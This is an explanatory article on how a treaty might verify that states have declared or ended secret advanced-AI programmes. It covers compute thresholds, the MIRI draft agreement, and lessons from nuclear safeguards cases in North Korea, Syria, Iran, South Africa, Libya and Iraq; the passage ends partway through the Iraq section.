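# Verifying that states have disclosed or abandoned secret AI programmes

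## What would a treaty have to verify about secret AI programmes?

AI treaty verification means checking whether states keep to agreed limits on advanced artificial intelligence. The idea comes from nuclear and chemical arms control, where states declare what they hold, inspectors compare the declarations with what they find, and the other parties keep watch with their own satellites and intelligence services. No existing treaty limits advanced AI, but several research groups have drafted one that would. A state could sign any of these drafts, declare most of its AI work and continue the rest in secret, and its rivals would suspect it of this even if it were honest.

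The dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 include no verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) ask for verification that would very probably detect a violation, and would do so before the violator gained a meaningful lead. They also assume that someone is actively trying to hide the violation.

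### How advanced AI is made

A modern AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. In training, an automated process repeatedly adjusts the weights using huge amounts of data until the outputs improve. Developers usually do most of this in a first stage, called pre-training, and then adapt the model in later rounds of post-training. The finished model is stored as a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it, a process called inference.

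Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised AI chips, wired together in a data centre that supplies power and cooling. Computing capacity is usually measured against the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can do as much computing as 1,000 H100s, whichever chips it holds. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. One H100 performs up to 989 trillion FLOP a second at 16-bit precision. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

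The other big input is research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and that a much smaller group, probably hundreds, is critical to the most advanced work. Such people find better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three a year, according to the estimate Scher and colleagues use.

Treaty designers start from chips because chips are the ingredient an outsider can most easily check. A panel of independent scientists gives five reasons for this in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Advanced AI requires compute, large amounts of compute are detectable, others can withhold it, it can be measured, and few companies control its supply (one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips). Model weights and ideas have few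 of these properties. Because weights fit on a storage drive and people can carry ideas in their heads, it is harder to verify that a secret programme has ended than to verify the size of a data centre.

### What the limits would apply to

"Frontier AI" is the broadest term in use. The UN Scientific Advisory Board applies it to general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, so its meaning changes every few months. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that performs at human level across all cognitive domains. The older, looser term "strong AI" usually means the same thing. Scher and colleagues describe artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and for legal purposes define it as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

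No inspector could apply that legal definition in advance. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but they acknowledge that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. They therefore limit the amount of compute instead, and presume that unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. Inspectors can then establish a violation by counting operations, without having to determine what the developer intended.

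A treaty could use other yardsticks, such as perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed it in November 2026 as one benchmark for an industry limit on how far AI may surpass human abilities. But such a test needs access to the model, which a covert programme would not give. In official statements, "super intelligence" or "SI" may not mean AI that surpasses human abilities, because American officials have begun to use the terms for AI in general. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* explains the term this way.

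### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, published one of the most detailed draft agreements. Its parties would promise not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone in their territory from building it. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a Coalition Technical Body would collect declarations and coordinate inspections.

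Under the hardware rules, each party would have to locate every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) and bring it into a declared facility within 120 days. It would also hand over a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, connections to each other and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The Technical Body would coordinate the tracking of new chips from the factory onwards, and inspectors would monitor what the declared chips were being used for.

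Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would report the code and data in advance and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Models that predate the treaty would remain in use, but nobody could put more than 10^23 FLOP of further training into them. The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI markedly more capable or cheaper to train, spreads training over unmonitored computers, or improves AI chips.

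The draft relies on national intelligence, whistleblowers with a right to asylum, and challenge inspections to find whatever a party leaves out. Inspectors would get access to a suspected site within 24 hours, with at most 20 inspections a year in any one country. But a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so on a council of two, either superpower could block an inspection of itself. Both would run independent verification efforts and receive everything the Technical Body learns, which helps but would not get inspectors into a site that a party has closed to them. As a last resort, the draft would allow sabotage or military strikes against a violator's AI hardware.

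Scher and colleagues treat their numbers as guesses and say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. The register covers only hardware, but a full baseline declaration would also have to list models and projects, including classified ones.

### How large a violation would inspectors have to catch?

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals. Four focus on verification methods and leave the compute threshold open. The other four set a threshold, and the MIRI draft is the strictest of them. The remaining three are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues, including Koopmanschap; *A Narrow Path* (2025), led by Andrea Miotti; and Chapter 8 of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Miotti was still urging governments to prohibit superintelligent AI a year later (Miotti (2026), in *Governments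 Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*).

| Proposal | Training run banned above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Computing speed banned above (FLOP per second) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 | none | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none | none | none |
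| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 (about 10,000 H100s) | 10^17 (about 100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 (about 100,000 H100s) | 10^18 (about 1,000 H100s) |

The H100 figures in brackets are converted at 989 trillion operations a second per chip. *A Narrow Path* would also require a licence for changes of any size that make an existing model more capable.

The bans' compute limits differ by a factor of a thousand, which largely determines what inspectors have to look for. To finish an illegal run in 100 days, a state would need about 120 H100s to cross 10^24 operations and about 120,000 to cross 10^27, using Scher and colleagues' assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and chips busy half the time. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 100 H100-equivalents fit inside a 12-metre container and that 10,000 draw about 10 megawatts. The larger project would therefore need well over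 100 megawatts.

Scher and colleagues choose the low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because they want a margin for better algorithms. The high limit would avoid the search for containers, but perhaps only for a few years. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, what takes 10^27 FLOP today will take 10^24 in a little over six years. A treaty with the high limit would then require the small-scale search anyway, unless it had also slowed research on algorithms.

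### "We have told you everything" and "we have stopped"

A state that joins the treaty would have to support two claims that call for different evidence. The first is that its declaration is true and complete, and the second is that the banned work has ended.

Suppose a state declares twelve data centres with 300,000 chips. Inspectors visit all twelve, count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register and find that everything matches. They have established that the declaration is correct, but they have learned very little about whether it is complete, because there could be a thirteenth data centre. Nuclear inspectors also distinguish between correctness and completeness.

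Verifying that a state has declared every site means proving a negative. One undeclared site would disprove the claim, and visits to declared sites cannot confirm it, however many succeed. Inspectors can look for the traces a hidden site should leave, but if they find none, they can only be as confident as the search was thorough. An honest state will struggle to prove its compliance, because it has no hidden site to reveal and its records look just like those of a state that is cheating carefully.

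This problem is partly solvable for physical goods. If outsiders knew how many AI chips the world's factories had made and who bought them, they could subtract the declared chips from the total and ask about the rest. The first thing to settle about any baseline declaration is whether chip records are good enough for this. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if the treaty reliably tracked all new chips, the search for hidden old ones would be needed only once, when the agreement starts.

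Inspectors can fairly easily check a state's claim that it has stopped secret AI work at a site they can enter. Under the MIRI draft, chips whose use nobody can verify must be switched off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. Elsewhere, the claim depends on whether the state has disclosed every site, since inspectors can't confirm that work has ended at a site they don't know about. The claim must also remain true after the date of the declaration, because a halted programme can restart the following week.

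### Four forms of covert programme

The most familiar kind of secret programme is a hidden data centre, an undeclared building where a state runs chips it has kept out of the register, perhaps ones it bought years earlier or smuggled in. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but expected that governments might build them once they saw what was at stake. They also said that collecting chips into declared sites may not give enough assurance if a government sabotages its own collection effort. Verification would therefore depend on chip records and on whether verifiers could find the building using satellites, electricity data and informants.

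Secret AI work can be done on declared computers, without a hidden building. Even if the chips are registered and inspectors know the address, the operator could run a forbidden training job under the name of an ordinary commercial service, and a perfect chip count would not reveal it. Wasil and colleagues therefore separate unauthorised training from unauthorised data centres. To detect unauthorised training, inspectors would need some way of telling what a chip is computing without reading the owner's secrets. That is hardest at military and intelligence sites, where the MIRI draft would allow foreign inspectors less physical access. A government would probably also put a covert programme at these sites, so the treaty would need a way for states to disclose classified work safely.

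A treaty would also have to cover research that needs few chips. A small team looking for a more efficient training method, or for an alternative to today's neural networks, might use only commonly available hardware. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice large efforts, but are much less confident about small ones. The damage could still be large, since they cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Koopmanschap and Barten's three-part scheme, which covers hidden capacity, new chips and escape from monitored sites, deals only with hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) does address this kind of research, and its catalogue of 28 possible mechanisms has a separate group for covert projects. It is unclear whether a state could ever show that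 its researchers had stopped, but interviews and employment records may be better evidence than chip counts.

A state could also hide copies of a finished model. It might delete the weights in front of inspectors but keep a second copy in a safe, where it would draw no power and give off no heat. Models already published on the internet cannot be recalled. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many with openly released weights. In their draft, they accept that people will go on using these models and try only to prevent large amounts of further training.

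How much a hidden copy of a model matters depends on what the model can do. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, which made monitoring easier. That judgement is becoming outdated. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers may use powerful new models to develop more advanced successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. If models can do much of the research, a concealed copy and a modest stock of chips could replace many of the researchers whom inspectors would interview.

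## How do nuclear inspectors look for what a state has not declared?

Nuclear inspectors have checked states' declarations for more than fifty years, but for the first twenty or so they hardly looked for undeclared sites. They work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which reports to the UN. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five nuclear powers. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the IAEA check their nuclear material. These checks, called safeguards, at first showed mainly whether a declaration was correct. Methods for judging whether it was complete came later, after inspectors had missed secret facilities in countries they were already visiting.

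Inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because, as Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, acquiring either material is the hardest step towards a bomb. If inspectors can account for all of both materials, they need not worry much about bomb designs. In natural uranium, less than 1% of the atoms are uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosion. Enrichment plants, which usually use fast-spinning centrifuges, raise that share to a few per cent for power stations or to around 90% for bombs. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the used fuel.

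### Counting what a state has declared

A state sends the IAEA an initial report of its nuclear material and describes the facilities that hold it, except for mines, mills and some waste stores. The operators then keep accounts of the material, which inspectors check on site. Baker thinks even a false report helps inspectors, because the state has to invent many details that a visit to a single facility may disprove.

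For each area of a facility, the operator compares the amount that should be there with the amount found at a stocktaking:

*Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock*

If a plant started the year with 100 kg of plutonium, received 40 kg, shipped 35 kg and now holds 104.2 kg, then 0.8 kg is unaccounted for. Some material sticks to pipes, and no instrument measures a radioactive liquid or powder perfectly, so the unaccounted-for amount is rarely exactly zero, even when no one has taken any plutonium.

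Inspectors judge the gap against a "significant quantity", the IAEA's estimate of how much material a state needs for one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The amount is larger for less concentrated material, at 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. Baker reports that critics think a competent designer could build a bomb with between an eighth and a half of these amounts.

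Inspectors can reliably detect a loss from a plant's accounts only if it is large compared with the measurement error. Suppose that measurement errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year when nothing is missing. They should then investigate only gaps larger than 1.65σ. A real loss must be at least 3.3σ to have a 95% chance of exceeding that threshold, so detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium requires a σ of about 2.4 kg or less. Measurements at a small store can be that precise. But if a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg a year and its σ is 1% of that, or 80 kg, inspectors would miss a loss of 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, about three times in four. At such plants they need more frequent stocktakings and evidence besides the accounts.

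Inspectors also cannot measure every container precisely. If a store holds 500 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, the state could take 8 kg by emptying four cans or by removing 80 grams from each of a hundred. A rough weighing is enough to identify an empty can, but inspectors must weigh about 220 cans at random to have a 90% chance of including one. Identifying a can with 80 grams missing takes a more sensitive instrument, but a random sample of eleven will usually include one because there are so many. IAEA inspectors combine quick checks on many containers with precise checks on a few, as Baker describes, and aim for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material. They normally return every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon.

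Before leaving a site, an inspector closes a container with a tamper-indicating seal that is hard to counterfeit, or points a video camera at it. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the footage shows nobody opening the container, the last count still holds. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. Once it is lost, inspectors have to measure the material again.

In design checks, inspectors compare the floor plans a state submits with the actual building, both during and after construction. They sometimes use equipment that can detect altered rooms or underground spaces nearby. Without these checks, an operator could add a pipe or an exit that bypassed all the measuring points.

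### How North Korea's declaration failed

Inspectors had their best-known success with these methods in North Korea, after its initial report of May 1992. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, roughly 1% of a significant quantity, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples of dust and waste at the Yongbyon nuclear centre. One isotope of plutonium decays into americium at a steady rate, and reprocessing removes any americium that has already formed, so laboratories can date the separation from the amount of americium in a sample. The samples pointed to several operations over about three years. North Korea had therefore made more plutonium than it had declared, but nobody could say whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

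In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, a visit beyond the routine ones, at two undeclared sites in North Korea that it believed held waste from the missing operations. American satellite photographs showed that North Korea had tried to disguise one of them. The government said the sites were military, refused access and announced in March that it would leave the NPT. Years of diplomacy followed, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

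The inspectors had needed less than a year to show that the declaration was false. They did not have to prove that North Korea was building a bomb, because the IAEA may report a state to the UN Security Council when it cannot verify compliance, and a refused inspection can be grounds for that. Baker sums up the principle as "guilty until verified innocent", although in practice the IAEA doesn't report every anomaly or refusal. Governments decide what happens after a report.

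### A reactor on nobody's list

The IAEA did not learn of the reactor at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria through nuclear material accounting, because Syria had never declared the site or any material there. Israeli aircraft bombed the building in September 2007. The United States told the IAEA in April 2008 that it believed the building had been a reactor, and inspectors arrived that June, after Syria had cleared the ruins and built over them. They found uranium particles that did not match anything in Syria's declared stock. Syria said the particles came from Israeli munitions and did not allow a second visit.

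The IAEA also compared Syria's explanations with its purchases. Between 2002 and 2006, the Syrian atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that can shield against radiation. Syria said it was for hospital radiotherapy rooms. As Baker recounts, the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration, and the Syrian agency stopped the deliveries after the bombing. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the bombed building had "very likely" been a reactor. Foreign intelligence had found it, and the IAEA reached its conclusion almost four years after the bombing, too late to stop the project.

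Baker lists Iran, Iraq and Libya alongside Syria as states that built secret facilities under standard safeguards without the IAEA noticing. In Iraq, some of the work went on in buildings next to declared ones. Yet Baker finds no state that tried, over about fifty years, to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under standard safeguards. Inspections at declared sites probably worked well enough to push cheating elsewhere.

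The negotiators who designed the system around 1970 knowingly left this gap. They expected national intelligence services to find and report secret plants, and doubted that many states could build a complete fuel supply on their own. They also had no good detection method to offer the IAEA, and thought governments would refuse to let inspectors roam their territory.

### What the Additional Protocol added

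Iraq's programme came to light after the 1991 Gulf War, and in 1997 the IAEA adopted the model for a second agreement, the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must declare its nuclear material and the activities that support a nuclear programme, including uranium mining, centrifuge manufacturing and research that uses no nuclear material. It must also declare every building on a nuclear site. A secret enrichment plant needs centrifuges and uranium, so these declarations give inspectors more chances to notice supplies that go to no declared customer. An undeclared centrifuge workshop would itself be strong evidence of a secret programme, since an honest state has little reason to hide one.

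Inspectors can visit declared places with 24 hours' notice, and they can ask to see almost anywhere else in the country. At those other places they start with environmental sampling: they wipe surfaces with a cloth, which a laboratory checks for particles of nuclear material. If the samples don't settle the question, inspectors may look around and use other instruments. A state that says it cannot open a building must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them by other means, for example at an adjacent location. The IAEA chooses where to go, whereas the MIRI draft would let either superpower block a challenge inspection of itself.

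Sampling is powerful once inspectors know where to wipe, and they learn that mainly from national intelligence agencies. Baker considers these tips irreplaceable, even though the agencies share them voluntarily and inconsistently. Tips alone are not enough, because other governments have reason to distrust a rival's spies. An IAEA inspection can support an accusation with evidence that those governments will accept.

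Every year the IAEA evaluates each state as a whole. If it finds no diversion of declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The inspectors infer that nothing is hidden from a search that found nothing. The IAEA then relaxes some routine inspections. States without an Additional Protocol cannot receive this conclusion, and even cooperative states with one may wait years for it. According to IAEA figures in Baker, evaluations for 2021 were still under way for 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, and the proportion had been similar before the pandemic.

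Baker knows of no state that built or ran a secret plant for making nuclear material while under an Additional Protocol. This is encouraging, but the record is short, and the states most likely to cheat can decline to sign. Syria and North Korea never brought an Additional Protocol into force.

### How the IAEA lost track of Iran's uranium

The IAEA has investigated undeclared nuclear work in Iran for most of the time since 2002, and began a major new inquiry in 2019 (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025, *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*). Iran applied the Additional Protocol provisionally from 2003 to 2006 and again after the 2015 nuclear deal. Inspectors used the protocol to take samples at three suspected sites, at least some of which other states had pointed out. Baker reports that they found man-made uranium particles at all three, and that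 Iran struggled to explain them.

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol, and inspectors lost access to undeclared places and to the workshops that make centrifuges. They continued to inspect declared facilities and to ask about four locations where Iran had never declared its nuclear activities and material. By May 2025 the IAEA had clear evidence of past violations there but none of a current secret programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. The Permanent Mission of Iran in Vienna's *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* argued that the lack of evidence of military diversion confirmed that the programme was peaceful. But the lack of evidence proved rather little, because inspectors could not visit the undeclared places where a secret programme might be hidden.

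On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents member states, found Iran non-compliant. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. Before the attacks, the agency had inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

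The last estimate of the uranium stock therefore dates from the day the attacks began. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026), Iran had an estimated 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on that day, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material. At 60%, 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities. Since the attacks, the IAEA has been unable to give the stock's size, composition or location.

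Inspectors returned to some undamaged facilities under an agreement signed in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran ended the agreement that November. A second war began on 28 February 2026. By June, the Bushehr power station was the only one of Iran's declared facilities that inspectors had seen in the latest reporting period.

Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan, but inspectors have never seen it and cannot check whether the declaration is correct. They had planned their first visit for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. The IAEA said in its report of 13 November 2026 that it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

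The IAEA still has satellite pictures, which in early 2026 showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium, according to the agency's June report. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in October that he saw no sign of Iran rebuilding its damaged plants. Satellite pictures can reveal rebuilding because it takes months of visible construction, but they can't show what vehicles are carrying, and a few vehicles are enough to move 440 kg of uranium.

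In September 2026 the IAEA Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. According to the November report, the IAEA cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material, but it has not found that Iran did so. Iran answers that inspections cannot resume normally while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear facilities, according to The Times of Israel.

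### What carries over to AI

Baker, who did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI, is cautiously optimistic that the main problems of verifying AI could become no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed, provided that researchers first develop secure ways of checking chips without exposing their owners' secrets. But he limits this claim to training that uses thousands of specialised chips in data centres. The stricter proposals for an AI treaty would ban training runs that need only a hundred or so chips, and his reasoning gives much less cause for optimism about verifying such a ban.

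Within those limits, chips suit the accounting method better than plutonium does. They are separate objects that inspectors can count, and they can carry serial numbers. They don't leave residue in pipes as plutonium does, so measurement error cannot mask a shortfall in the records. Baker adds that the supply chain for advanced chips is far more concentrated than the one for uranium. The weak point is the opening stock, because a chip that the state left out of its first declaration never enters the balance.

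The balance equation works because matter is conserved. If plutonium leaves a store, that store holds less of it. But copying model weights leaves the original file unchanged, so no stocktaking could reveal the copy.

AI also has no obvious equivalent of environmental sampling, according to Baker, who notes that nuclear inspectors have never had to verify what a computer was doing. A data centre draws power and gives off heat while it runs, but once a training job has finished and the operator has erased its files, the chips may carry no trace of it. The dust at Yongbyon helped inspectors reconstruct work done before their first visit, whereas AI inspectors would depend on records made at the time, such as a tamper-evident log built into the chip, or on people who remember the work.

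A break in monitoring an AI programme would do more lasting damage than the break in Iran has. If inspectors get into the Isfahan tunnels and find the uranium, they can weigh it, measure its enrichment and account for most of the material. After a similar absence from a data centre, they could confirm that every chip was still in place but not learn whether the chips had trained a banned model or where its weights had gone.

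Inspectors would also have less time to detect a banned run. If 120 chips need a hundred days to finish one, 1,200 chips could finish it in about ten. Visits every one or three months, which suit most nuclear material, would come too late, so inspectors would need equipment that stays in place and records continuously.

States may be more reluctant to declare their sites than Baker expected in 2023. He argued that fears about revealing locations were manageable, since nearly all states had disclosed their nuclear energy facilities and the United States and the Soviet Union had told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Declared facilities in Iran have since been bombed, and Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the strikes, according to The Business Times. A government about to list its data centres would have to consider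 the risk of attack, especially under a treaty like the MIRI draft, which allows military strikes as a last resort.

Baker recommends starting with a limited inspection system that parties can easily strengthen, because all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. This may be the only politically realistic way to begin, but it is risky for AI if the first version covers only declared data centres and postpones the power to search elsewhere. The IAEA could adopt some improvements by majority vote, but wider access needed each state's ratification. It took six years after the discovery of Iraq's programme to agree on the text of the Additional Protocol, and Iran, which signed it in 2003, has still not ratified it.

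## What happened when states said they had given up secret weapons programmes?

Between 1991 and 2013, South Africa, Libya, Iraq, Syria and Russia each admitted to a secret nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme and said it was over. This is closer to what an AI treaty would ask of a state that joins than the denials nuclear inspectors usually deal with. Other governments came to believe South Africa, and seem to have been right. They believed Libya too soon, disbelieved Iraq when its claim had become largely true, and never fully trusted Syria or Russia.

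Kelley (2023) compares South Africa, Iraq and Libya in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*. He is an American nuclear weapons engineer who took part in the inspections of all three countries.

### South Africa

South Africa began secret research on nuclear explosives in 1971, officially for mining, and redirected it to weapons in 1974. When the government stopped production in November 1989, South Africa had six complete devices and a uranium core for a seventh, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). Armscor, a state arms company, had built five of the six at a plant called the Circle, about 15 km from the main nuclear research centre at Pelindaba. In February 1990 the president ordered Armscor to dismantle the devices. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and had melted down the last of the bomb uranium by 6 September, ten days before its safeguards agreement took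 effect.

Its initial report that October listed a large stock of highly enriched uranium but did not explain what it had been for, and the agreement did not require an explanation. As Kelley recalls, outside observers correctly concluded that it came from a weapons programme. The government took almost 17 months to confirm this.

Meanwhile, the IAEA had to work out whether the declared stock was everything South Africa had made. The material came from a pilot enrichment plant at Pelindaba, which had produced it between January 1978 and November 1989 and was already partly in pieces. Inspectors could no longer watch the plant run, but they could draw up their usual balance for the uranium-235 that had passed through it:

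*Uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses*

If South Africa had kept back some bomb material, the right-hand side would be too small. Safeguards agreements require operators to keep records for only five years. Many of the South African records went back to the mid-1970s but "fortunately" still existed, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). South Africa first offered the plant's operating records. The inspectors asked for more and received the plant's material accounts, figures for imports and movements between plants, and data on electricity use since 1980.

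The sum did not balance at first. The inspectors suspected the depleted uranium, the large stream left over after the plant had removed some of the uranium-235. The managers thought it was worth little money, and they had no formal programme for measuring it. In 100 tonnes of depleted uranium, an error of 0.025 percentage points in the share of uranium-235 comes to 25 kg, or one significant quantity.

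The team needed another year and four more visits to shrink the gap. They reviewed particular periods when the plant was running or shut down and questioned officials about them. They also estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, using many thousands of operating records and technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to its process. In September 1993 the IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that both the balance and the plant's capacity fitted the declared amount. This evidence probably persuaded people because a forger would have had to alter fifteen years of production, maintenance and electricity records and keep them consistent with one another.

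But the same inspectors had learned little about the bombs. In September 1992 the IAEA reported no evidence that the list of facilities was incomplete, although the list omitted the Circle, which Armscor had decontaminated before the agreement took effect. The inspectors had also asked to see a site in the Kalahari Desert, where they were told that a metal building was an air force store and workshop. The 1993 report places two shafts for nuclear tests at that site. The inspectors had been right about the uranium but did not know what it had been for. Similarly, if an AI declaration covered only present holdings, a state could truthfully list every chip without mentioning the banned model it had trained on them.

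President F. W. de Klerk disclosed South Africa's nuclear weapons programme on 24 March 1993. A week earlier he had ordered officials to destroy its documents, and they finished the day before he spoke. An IAEA team that included weapons experts had to work from what was left, so they interviewed staff, compared the numbers on surviving parts with construction logbooks and dismantling lists, and audited the uranium transfers between Armscor and the atomic energy corporation. Armscor had returned all the highly enriched uranium, but nobody had recorded the transfers of natural and depleted uranium to the programme, because staff had treated them as ordinary metal. In July inspectors watched workers fill the test shafts with sand and reinforced concrete.

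Kelley estimates that the weapons investigation in South Africa took about 30 person-days in the field and the uranium work took hundreds. South Africa let the inspectors go wherever they asked, but kept its foreign suppliers and military delivery systems off limits. Kelley thinks neither restriction hindered the inspectors. The main picture was clear within six months, yet the IAEA did not draw its broader conclusion until 2010. By then it had lost its files on the day-to-day inspections, and when some of them turned up in 2008, someone shredded them. Without those files, the best example of verified disarmament would be hard to recheck.

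### Libya

Libya had bought thousands of parts for enrichment centrifuges from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In October 2003 Britain and other states intercepted a large shipment, and in December Libya announced it was giving up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It also handed over nuclear bomb drawings that Western intelligence agencies had not known it had. Admitting to the centrifuges proved little about Libya's honesty, because they were already partly exposed. Handing over the drawings was better evidence, because Libya could probably have kept them secret.

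Only two inspectors, Kelley and a French colleague, looked into the weapons work. They had one day with the drawings before the United States and Britain took the drawings away, and they used it to list the machines and explosives Libya would have needed to build the device. They then asked to see the places that might have them. After visiting about 20 sites, they concluded that Libya's claim to have done no work on an actual weapon was largely true. AI inspectors could use a training plan in a similar way, by working out what chips, power and staff it required, and how many or how much of each, then looking for them.

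The inspectors had little independent information. No IAEA member state briefed them, and they chose the sites together with the Libyan agency that had run the programme. Kelley noticed that everything Libya declared lay within about 100 km of the capital, in a country more than a thousand kilometres across. Libya also refused to hand over government orders and financial records. Kelley believes officials were hiding corruption rather than weapons, and he may be right, but an outsider could not tell which from the refusal alone.

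Libya's declaration of its chemical weapons was false. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in early 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the convention, did not detect that anything was missing. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new government declared several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent that his government had left out. The shells added little to the declared stock, and there was no sign of an active programme behind them. But a state held up as a model of voluntary disarmament had kept usable weapons for over seven years.

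Other governments had closed the questions about Libya's nuclear programme within months. According to Kelley, once they had lifted sanctions, Libya quickly stopped cooperating because it had got what it wanted.

### Iraq

Iraq secretly worked on several ways of enriching uranium in the 1980s while IAEA inspectors visited its declared sites. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and described only what the IAEA already knew.

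Iraq had to admit inspectors to any building and let them question anyone. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and a special IAEA team handled the nuclear work. UNSCOM thought the job might take 90 days. Nuclear inspectors alone spent about 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995. That was about a hundred times the effort of the weapons investigation in either South Africa or Libya, according to Kelley's figures.

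Foreign intelligence services told the inspectors where to look, and sometimes gave them the serial numbers of machines that European companies had sold to Iraq. In September 1991 the inspectors raided two office buildings before dawn. Iraqi forces held them in a car park for several days because they refused to hand over the papers they had found, which included two progress reports on the bomb programme. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the military head of the nuclear weapons programme, defected to Jordan. Iraq blamed him for the concealment and released a large batch of documents. Its later declarations ran to hundreds of pages, and inspectors eventually judged the nuclear part largely complete.

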